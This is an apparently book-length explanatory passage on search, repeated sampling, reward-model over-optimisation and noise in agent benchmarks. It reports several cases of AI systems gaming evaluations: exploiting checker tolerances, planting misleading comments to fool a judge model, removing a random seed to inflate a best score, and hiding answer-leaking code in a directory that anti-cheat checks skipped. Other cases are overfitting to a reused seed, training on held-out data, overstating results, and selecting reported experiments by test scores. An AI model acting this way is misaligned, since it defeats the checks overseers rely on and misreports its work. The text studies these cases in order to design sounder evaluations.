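It was also not the first method to use 48 multiplications. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on the identity

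a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The last two products depend only on a row of the first matrix or a column of the second, so the program can calculate them once and reuse them. For 4 × 4 matrices, this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But the identity holds only if the order of multiplication makes no difference, as with numbers. Order does matter for matrices, so Winograd's method fails when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix.

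AlphaEvolve's method works with blocks, so a program can apply it repeatedly. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds would take (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs. The extra additions may cancel that saving in practice. Later in 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a block method that also needs 48 multiplications but uses no complex numbers, which made the improvement available for real matrices.

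### The trial on 67 mathematical problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors tested AlphaEvolve much more broadly, on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The range of problems makes the results better evidence of general usefulness than a single record, although the researchers chose problems that a computer could score.

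The search was also very good at finding weaknesses in the checking code. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first checker treated distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners so close together that the differences between their distances fell within that margin. Exact arithmetic prevents this kind of solution.

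The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. A checker that looks only at selected moments would miss a sofa that cuts through the wall between those moments. To prevent such exploits, the researchers counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts designing such evaluators spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that guided it to valid solutions. Much of the knowledge in a finished result may therefore come from the people who kept revising the problem they gave AlphaEvolve.

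### When a model does the scoring

Some tasks have no exact check. Dharna and colleagues describe two systems that used a model as the evaluator and an archive based on MAP-Elites. One, ACES, generated programming puzzles and tried to fill categories with puzzles that required different skills. A second language model read each puzzle and assigned its category.

In one test, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The generating model began adding comments at the top of its code listing skills the puzzle did not need, and the judging model copied those skills into its labels. The archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles, but many were mislabeled. The researchers fixed this by showing the judging model the code without comments.

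The other system, Rainbow Teaming, searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates in an archive. Some of the mutated prompts were so unusual that the classifier labelled safe answers unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers with one another, which was harder to fool.

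### What chance adds to the model's knowledge

Language models are trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, so an evolved program could have come from the training data. Novikov doubts this happened with FunSearch's cap sets. He told Dharna and colleagues that the models were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the subject, and he attributed the success to many small improvements in the code.

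The AlphaEvolve paper compares the full system with a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time. That version could still sample many different answers, but it could not build on earlier successes. The full system did better on both test problems, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. This shows that accumulated selection improves results beyond what the model's knowledge and repeated sampling achieve alone. The comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness, because both versions sampled their answers.

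Later systems offer some evidence about how the design of the search affects results. *CodeEvolve* (2025, latest version March 2026) presents an open-source system that uses islands and can run on models with public weights. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, but its developers did not run AlphaEvolve themselves, so differences in models and computing budgets could explain part of that result. They did run two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with matching settings and budgets, and CodeEvolve outperformed them on six of nine problems. The way a system chooses and varies its programs is a more likely cause of this advantage, though chance variation between runs can also affect a comparison on nine problems.

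Replacing blind mutations with a language model's edits also has a drawback, similar to that of AlphaGo's prior probabilities, because the model rarely proposes changes that look wrong to programmers. Thompson's circuit passed through stages whose output, he wrote, would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A model trained on designers' work might never have suggested such circuits, whereas random mutation flipped each of the 1,800 digits with the same probability.

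## Repeated sampling: many attempts by a language model and a choice among them

AlphaEvolve builds each new program on earlier ones. A simpler method is to give a language model the same problem many times, keep the attempts separate and choose one answer at the end.

### From one attempt to 250

Brown and colleagues measured in 2024 how much extra attempts help language models solve problems. They used two sets of mathematics problems, a set of formal proofs, a set of programming-contest problems and SWE-bench Lite, which contains real issues from open-source software projects. For most of these sets, they sampled 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code, so they limited the model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, to 250 attempts per issue. They used each project's own tests to check whether an attempt had worked.

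The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts per issue, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

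Some weak models gained even more. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But more attempts don't help if a model has practically no chance of writing a correct solution. The Pythia models, which probably saw less code in training, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts.

Because these sets mix easy problems with very hard ones, coverage rises much more slowly than the formula for a single problem would suggest. The researchers found that it often follows the curve

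c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench results has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It passes through 32% at 10 attempts and 44% at 50, and would reach 65% at 1,000. The curve describes many models and tasks well, but not all. One Llama model's results on formal proofs clearly departed from it.

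### Attempts that fail together

Extra attempts help much less when a system succeeds or fails on the same tasks every time. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. Astra completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so allowing five attempts instead of one raised its success rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

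Astra's runs varied. On one spreadsheet task, they took from two to seven rounds of actions, but all of them got full marks. Variation between runs raises coverage only if some runs succeed where others fail.

Coding agents with lower success rates still gain a lot from repeated attempts. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 issues. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the issues with one attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. A stronger agent, based on Devstral-2, solved 63.5% with one attempt, 76.2% at least once in five, and 49.1% in all five.

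Two runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and ended in different solutions. This happened even at temperature 0, because the software that runs the models introduces small numerical differences. The same agent's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs, so a reported improvement of two or three points from a single run may be luck.

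### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version.

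The researchers concluded that this training makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, but that the model loses some rare ones. A base model might also guess some answers correctly, so they read its solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution was properly reasoned.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model. After training, the model solved 29 problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely word. The base model also solved all 29 when it made 64 random attempts at each.

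Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that coverage falls but argue that the model could still gain new abilities. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is practically zero. More training on that problem can't raise its coverage at 256 attempts, but it still shifts probability towards the solutions the model already favours.

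In one experiment, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters trained for 20 passes through the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average success rate on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

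A few of the newly solved problems may be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. A second experiment, in which the researchers trained the model only on problems it had just failed on all eight attempts, gives better evidence. The trained model's coverage rose above the base model's on both of the harder tests.

With standard training, a model learns nothing from problems on which all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that GRPO, a widely used method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the comparison gives no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Chen and colleagues got around this by making every failed attempt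 less likely.

Cai and colleagues instead had a teacher model write solutions to a few problems at the edge of the student model's ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average coverage at 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than that of the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the teacher added outside knowledge, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend what a student can solve.

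*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which some models learned to solve artificial problems by reasoning only forwards or only backwards, and another model learned both methods. Reinforcement learning helped the last model choose the better method for each problem. The other models' performance levelled off because each had learned only one method.

Other kinds of training can also narrow a model's choices. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that models trained to imitate good moves in board games lost more variety than their gain in accuracy required. Showing them several equally good moves per position partly prevented this. The effect of training also depends on the task. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a conventionally prepared model's coverage at 64 attempts in mathematics but lowered it in programming.

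The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mainly improves the model's choices on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of the base model's ability. This would fit most of the results above, although they come largely from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

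### Choosing the right answer

Coverage overstates what a user gets if nothing can identify the correct attempt. When Brown and colleagues tested a Llama model on mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answer by taking the most common one, or by using a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears in only 1% of the samples.

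With a formal proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, success equals coverage. Software tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could give different results for the same code. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

When a checker rejects a correct answer, the search wastes an attempt. When it accepts a wrong one, the user may rely on it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 0.1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Per attempt, the true-success rate is 0.1% and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is 0.999%, about ten times as high. If the user takes the first answer that passes, the results are:

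| Attempts allowed | Coverage | User gets a correct answer | User gets a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% | 60.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

The chance of getting a correct answer never exceeds 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.999), or 9.1%, however many attempts the user allows. A checker that accepted only one wrong answer in 10,000 would raise this limit to 91%.

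The same checker works well on an easier problem. If 10% of attempts are correct and 0.9% are wrong but pass, about 92% of accepted answers are right. Suppose half the problems are of this easier kind and half are hard, and the user can't tell them apart. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and no answer scores 0. The average score peaks at about 0.30 with 23 attempts per problem, then falls to 0.14 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. It falls because most of the easy problems already have an answer, so the extra attempts mainly find wrong answers to the hard ones.

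### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model gives each answer a number instead of a pass or fail. In a best-of-N search, the answer with the highest score usually gets part of that score from an error in its favour, so it tends to score lower when someone measures it again. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. As N grows, the search also finds answers with larger errors.

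Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. They then drew many answers to each prompt, selected the one with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score. As the number of answers grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

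The researchers measured the strength of selection by its KL divergence, which describes how far it shifts the answers away from the model's usual distribution. For best-of-N, with natural logarithms, the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

To see why, suppose u is the probability that a random sample from the model scores below a given answer. That answer wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). This factor is at most N, so selection can't make any answer, including a harmful one, more than N times as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected answers. The N contributes log N, and the u^(N−1) contributes −(N − 1)/N. The result is exact if scores never tie, and ties make the true divergence smaller.

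The divergence grows slowly, from 1.4 for 10 candidates to 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score is

d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain later. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 with 10 candidates, peaks at 1.00 with about 147, and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still held. Larger proxy models and more training data improved gold scores.

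Simple noise would not make the gold score fall. If true quality and the proxy's errors were independent and both followed bell curves, a higher proxy score would still mean higher quality on average. With equal variances, half of the winner's lead would be real and half luck. The gold score did fall, so the errors must have been of another kind. For example, an answer might have a feature that raises its proxy score but makes the answer worse. The gold model was only a stand-in for human readers, so the experiment does not show how many candidates are too many when people judge the answers.

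### How many candidates to draw

In practice, a developer sees the proxy score and not the true one, so the proxy score gives no warning of the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of training data affects the limit. They found that the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence that the developer allows. While K is the smaller of the two, stronger selection helps. Once log M is smaller, more selection adds little and risks over-optimisation, and only more data can raise the limit.

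For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1 when N is large. This suggests that the number of candidates should grow no faster than the number of relevant comparisons, M. Returns from more data also diminish quickly. When data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results for both best-of-N and another selection method. Their theory treats the quality of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve. It shows how the limit changes with the data but gives no stopping point for a particular question, so a developer still has to find one by checking some of the selected answers with a better judge.

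### Training for the best draw

Most of the methods above take a model trained to do well on average and then search its answers for a good one. Developers can also train the model directly to improve the best answer in a set of samples.

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues searched for formulas with a method called a risk-seeking policy gradient. In each round, the program draws a batch of formulas, finds the score that separates the top fraction from the rest, and raises the probability of each formula above that score in proportion to how far above it is. If the fraction is 5% and the batch has 100 formulas, only about five affect the update.

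For pass-or-fail tasks, the equivalent is to maximise coverage, which gives hard problems far more weight than easy ones. The trainer doesn't know the true success rates, so Chen and colleagues estimate the weights from eight attempts per problem. For coverage at 256 attempts, the estimated weight is 8.7 for a problem with no successes, 0.27 for one with a single success and less than 0.01 for the rest. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), skips problems whose weight is too low. In their experiments they set the weights for coverage at 16 attempts, a less extreme target, and compared the results with ordinary GRPO:

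| Model | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG kept most of the single-attempt gain without losing coverage on either test. BBG's ten-point lead over the base model on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems, because the test has only 30. Stopping training early is a simpler remedy. With a related method, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised coverage on another test from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the base model's 80.9%. It also lowered the single-attempt rate from 38.9% to 36.0%.

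*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) objects that training for coverage encourages exploration but gives little control over what the model explores. A large weight on an unsolved problem signals that the model's attempts failed but doesn't indicate what it should try instead.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) uses an objective that can move gradually between the average and the maximum. The objective is the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and β sets how much the best results count. With β = 1, a policy that always scores 0.5 has a higher objective than one that scores 1 in 10% of attempts and 0 otherwise (0.50 versus 0.16). With β = 10, the riskier policy has the higher objective (7.7 versus 5.0).

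The researchers report that their system, using an open-weight model, set new records on a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős and in a competition to write fast code for graphics chips. The system also reuses its best earlier solutions as starting points, so these results do not show how much the objective contributed by itself. This kind of objective also rewards an agent for making its results more variable, even if its average performance gets worse.

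## An agent in NetHack that raised its variance to get a higher best score

An agent can seek variable results without being trained to, if it works out that only its best score will count. Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, report such a case from the development of a benchmark at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The benchmark has 134 long tasks, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. An agent can submit its work to a hidden judge many times, and the benchmark tracks its best score so far.

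One task is to write a program that plays NetHack, a game that builds a new dungeon each time. During development, an agent recognised that more variance would improve its chance of a favourable evaluation, so it removed a fixed random seed. Across 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484.

If the judge reuses its games, 311 submissions of a program with a fixed seed all get the same score. Without the fixed seed, the program makes new random choices in each submission, so its score can change.

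Zhu and colleagues found this case while checking agents' records for ways of raising scores without the ability being tested. They class it as a development diagnostic, not an official model result, and say they revised or excluded the affected tasks. They do not name the model or give the spread of the 311 scores. Luck may not explain the whole gap between the mean score and the best score, because an agent can improve its program between submissions, and poor early versions lower the mean.

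### What 311 tries are worth

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, give the standard formula for the expected best of several draws. If N scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), the highest is on average

mean + c_N × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the mean. The factor c_N depends only on the number of draws and is about 2.9 for 311 draws.

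In a made-up example, a steady policy has a mean score of 500 and a standard deviation of 50, while an erratic one has a mean of 450 and a standard deviation of 300.

| Submissions | c_N | Expected best, steady policy | Expected best, erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 450 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 528 | 619 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 577 | 912 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 625 | 1,202 |
| 311 | 2.89 | 644 | 1,317 |

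The erratic policy has a lower average score than the steady one, but a higher expected best score once each has made at least two submissions. Extra submissions soon add little because c_N grows slowly. Doubling the number of submissions from 311 to 622 would raise the steady policy's expected best by only about 10 points, while doubling its standard deviation would raise it by 144.

The formula fits the NetHack scores only roughly. If all 311 had come from one normal distribution, a best score of 1,501 would suggest a standard deviation of about 350, which would put about 8% of the scores below zero. NetHack scores start at zero, so the real distribution was probably lopsided, with a few very high results. A lopsided distribution creates the same incentive, and a long upper tail can make it stronger.

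### Cheating or a correct reading of the rule

Removing a seed breaks no obvious rule. If only the best of 311 scores counts, the erratic policy is the right choice. Some researchers train models for their best draw rather than their average one.

Raising variance to get a higher best score is useful when the lucky result can be reused. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices works every time, however many failed attempts came before it. But a NetHack program that scores 1,501 once may score a third of that in its next games. The task was to write a program that plays well, and a high score that does not recur is poor evidence of that.

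The agent's move therefore counts as reward hacking, even though it followed the scoring rule. Zhu and colleagues list it under "evaluation hacking", but they also comment that a rule that selects the best of many scores can reward repeated sampling as well as a good policy.

A much clearer case on their list comes from a programming task in which the checks against cheating skipped one directory. An agent moved code that relied on a ready source of correct answers into that directory and scored 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended method scored 0.121. That agent got around a safeguard, whereas the NetHack agent exploited a weakness in how the benchmark summarised honest scores. Anyone who saw both the NetHack program's best score and its mean could have judged it fairly.

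### Repairing the score

After finding these cases, Zhu and colleagues limited the number of submissions, imposed waiting times between them, and began using hidden sets of seeds to test programs that involve chance. The hidden seeds also address another problem, where an agent fitted a walking robot's controller to a seed that the judge reused. The researchers say these measures do not stop every attack.

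Averaging over several games reduces the reward for variance, but slowly. Suppose each submission's score is the mean of 100 independent games. The standard deviation of that mean is a tenth of that for one game, so it falls to 5 for the steady policy and 30 for the erratic one. With 311 submissions, the expected best score is then 514 for the steady policy and 537 for the erratic one, so the erratic policy still wins. The judge would need to average more than about 210 games per submission for the steady policy to win. With a limit of ten submissions, about 60 games would be enough.

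A simpler remedy is to let the agent submit as often as it likes, have it choose one final program, and score that program on new games. The expected scores are then 500 and 450, no matter how many programs the agent submitted earlier. The agent can still explore freely, because failed experiments don't lower its final score.

Scoring an agent by the mean of all its submissions would also remove the reward for variance, but it would penalise exploration. If an agent tried ten risky ideas and nine failed, its mean would be low even if the tenth produced an excellent program. A better measure is the final program's average score over many trials.

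The finished benchmark keeps the NetHack task but now tests a program over several generated games. Its learning curves still use the best score so far. On NetHack, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 41.9 out of 100 over three 12-hour runs, while GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 20 and 23. GLM-5.1's scores had a standard deviation of 16.2, so three runs are too few to tell which of the last three models is better.

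A best score rises with repetition alone, so Zhu and colleagues tested how much of the improvement in long runs came from learning. They gave Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs with nothing carried over. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six separate runs. More chances to be lucky cannot easily explain that difference, since the total time was the same, but the test covered only one model.

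### Five programs for one idea

Automated research systems are also subject to the optimiser's curse when they try several ideas and continue with the one that scored best. Suppose a system tests five changes that have no effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest-scoring change will appear to help by 1.16 points on average, but measuring it again will show no gain on average.

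Repeating the measurement is not enough to show whether an idea works, because an idea such as "remove the correlations between the input variables" leaves many decisions to the programmer, and one program may turn out better than another. Ning and colleagues call this variation the implementation lottery. In a typical example, 12 programs for the same idea had accuracies between 86.25% and 87.5% on a test of 160 items, a difference of two items.

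To measure the effect, they collected 3,048 attempts by language-model agents to implement ideas on 31 prediction tasks. In each task, the agents had to improve on a standard program for sorting the rows of a table into categories. Some agents were limited to four model calls, while others had a longer session in which they could read and edit files freely.

The main comparison used 18 of the tasks, with four ideas per task, and the agents wrote five programs for each idea. The researchers chose the idea with the best average, kept its highest-scoring program, and tested that program on data not used in the choice. They then compared it with 12 new programs for the same idea. The table shows the average gains over the standard program in percentage points of accuracy, with deductions for programs that failed or strayed from the idea.

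| Agents | Chosen program when selected | Same program on new data | New programs for the same idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four model calls | about 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Longer session | about 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

On new data, the chosen program beat fresh implementations of its idea by 0.38 points with the tight limit (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and by 0.45 points in the longer sessions (0.05 to 1.12). The earlier drop from the first column to the second reflects both the optimiser's curse and a change in the amount of training data.

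A team that wants a working program should therefore keep the code. Among programs that implemented the same idea, those that did better on one set of data also tended to do better on another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. But before recommending the idea to others, a team should have it implemented again. Rerunning the same code with a new seed reveals little, because 69% to 83% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds the researchers tried.

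A few tasks account for most of the chosen program's average advantage over new ones, although the average stays positive whichever single task is left out. On the median task, the advantage was only 0.03 points with the tight limit and 0.02 in the longer sessions. In the longer sessions, among programs that a language model judged faithful to their idea, removing one task cuts the average advantage from 0.33 points to 0.01.

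The study's four main tests instead examined whether choosing by the average of several programs leads to better ideas than choosing by the best one or by a single program. None found a clear difference. All the agents in the main comparison used models from one family, and the ideas were of only four kinds. The study gives reason to distrust the size of a winning result, but it does not show that averaging would have led to better choices.

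### Choosing the result after seeing the test

A more serious error is to use test results to decide what to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can run a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They gave the systems an invented task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so the systems could not have seen the answers during training.

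Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts: training data to fit a model, validation data to choose among versions, and test data to keep for the end. Neither system used the test data to fit its models, but each chose which experiments to report using an internal reward that drew on test results. This reward favoured experiments that did well on the test, even when their training or validation results were weak.

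The paper would mislead even if each reported experiment were genuine, because readers would not see how many others had done worse. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for this kind of selective reporting and three other kinds of flaw. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the final paper, and 74% when it also saw the system's logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for papers produced by such systems.

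Logs help because they record the number of attempts, which affects the size of the optimiser's curse. A gain of 1.2 points is impressive from a single experiment with an error of one point, but unremarkable as the best of five such experiments. Even with complete logs, the auditor was wrong in about a quarter of cases, so publishing logs does not replace a new test.

### The better version that got away

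The same kind of selection can make an agent's final decision look worse than it was. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs that play games, including an unpublished dungeon game, and saved every version. They then tested the versions on 80 dungeons the agents had never seen. In many sessions, an earlier version scored higher than the one the agent delivered, which suggested that agents often abandoned their best work.

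Most of that difference was luck. If someone tests 40 versions on the same 80 dungeons, the best one scores highest partly because those dungeons happened to suit it. Huang and Xiao therefore chose the best version on half the dungeons and scored it on the other half. In the median session, the apparent gain over the delivered program fell from 0.05 to 0.01 on a scoring scale that also rewards speed. But 36 of the 100 sessions would still have gained at least 0.02 by delivering the version chosen this way.

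The agents tended to overestimate their final programs. Of 21 claims about a final program's success rate, 18 were higher than its result on the unseen dungeons. One likely cause is that the agents often did their last check only on dungeons they had already used. This happened in 65 of the 91 sessions that the agent ended itself.

The researchers tested whether new evidence would help by splitting sessions partway through and giving one branch fresh dungeons to check its work on. On average, that branch's final programs succeeded 12.4 percentage points more often than the other branch's. It did better in all nine pairs that finished, but three other pairs did not finish. The fresh dungeons therefore improved the programs as well as the estimates of their quality.

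### How much identical runs differ

Luck also affects comparisons between agents when nobody is trying to exploit it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this in *Identical Runs, Different Results* by repeatedly asking coding agents to improve the same program, which predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen on-time one, so guessing scores 0.5. The starting program scored 0.715.

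The researchers ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each with the same settings. The standard deviation between runs of a typical combination was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. If they had compared two combinations with three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pair. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

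Keeping the best of a few attempts worked much better than ranking the agents. The researchers took three runs and kept the one that did best on one set of flights. On a million other flights, it scored 0.0081 higher than a single run. The formula for the expected best predicts a gain of about 0.009, since c_N for three draws is 0.85. The test was large enough to keep measurement error small, so the scores varied mostly because the programs differed, and keeping the best one gave the user a better program.

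That result depended on first rejecting runs that broke the rules. In ten of the 312 runs, the final program trained on data reserved for evaluation or used statistics from the flights it was supposed to predict. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. At that rate, 20 attempts would have about a 48% chance of producing at least one such program, and a team that kept the best-scoring program would then usually select one that broke the rules.

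Even the programs that followed the rules had adapted to flights from 2006. The agents could check their work on flights from that year, and the million test flights also came from it. On a million flights from 2007, these programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program, a loss that fresh data from 2006 could not reveal.

Public benchmarks average over many tasks, which reduces the noise but does not remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues tested agents on 500 software issues and found that an agent's overall score typically had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, a developer who ran the benchmark ten times and published only the best result would gain about 2.3 points without improving the agent.

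Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each agent several times and calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, they calculated that detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs, while detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

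## Random seeds: agents that predict or select supposedly random events

The NetHack agent removed a fixed seed so that its own results would vary. If a fixed seed determines the "random" events in a test, an agent can benefit by adapting its behaviour to events that will recur, or by working out the seed and predicting them.

### From five coin tosses to the seed

An agent may need little information to predict supposedly random events. Suppose a game tosses a coin using the toy generator that multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. The coin lands heads whenever the number is 8 or more. With seed 1, the numbers are 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and 3, so the coin lands heads three times, tails once, heads four times and then tails twice. An agent that knows the seed can win every bet.

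An agent that knows the calculation but not the seed can try all 16 seeds and discard those that don't match the tosses it has seen. The first toss, which is heads, leaves eight possible seeds, and the next four tosses reduce them to five, three, two and one. From then on, the agent can predict every toss. If the game displayed the numbers, seeing one would be enough, because 8, for example, is always followed by 11.

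Real generators have many more seeds, but sometimes few enough to try them all. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) tests an attack on image generators, which turn random noise into a picture. PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, can produce this noise from a 32-bit seed, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. The researchers used 50 images from CivitAI, a website that publishes the seeds, so they could check their answers. Two server processors needed about 140 minutes per image to try every seed. At that speed, trying every 64-bit seed would take about 1.1 million years.

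### A walking robot fitted to one course

One task in *EdgeBench* is to produce a controller for a simulated two-legged robot. In the difficult version, the robot has to cross ground where the simulator places stumps and pits at random in each episode. A score of about 300 points means the robot reached the far end.

During development, the judge used the same seed for every submission, so the robot always faced the same course. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on that course but averaged only about 12 over 100 other episodes. Another agent tuned the settings of a small hand-written controller directly against the judge's scoring formula.

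An agent can fit a controller to a course in this way without learning the seed, by keeping the changes that raise the score. A controller that lifts a leg at exactly the right moment for one stump may trip when the stump is somewhere else.

If the judge had averaged scores over ten courses, and the controller had scored 12 on each of the other nine, its final score would have dropped to about 41. But if those ten courses had also stayed the same, an agent could have fitted its controller to all of them.

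### A bandit with predictable rewards

A bandit task is modelled on a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown average payouts. In each round, the player chooses one machine, called an arm, and sees only what that arm pays. The player must try different arms to find the good ones, but every round on a bad arm costs money.

In some versions, the best arm depends on the situation. For example, a news site might choose an article for each visitor and count a click as a payout. Before each choice, the program receives a list of numbers describing the visitor, called the context. Hidden parameters determine how likely each kind of visitor is to click each article, and a good program gradually estimates these parameters from the clicks.

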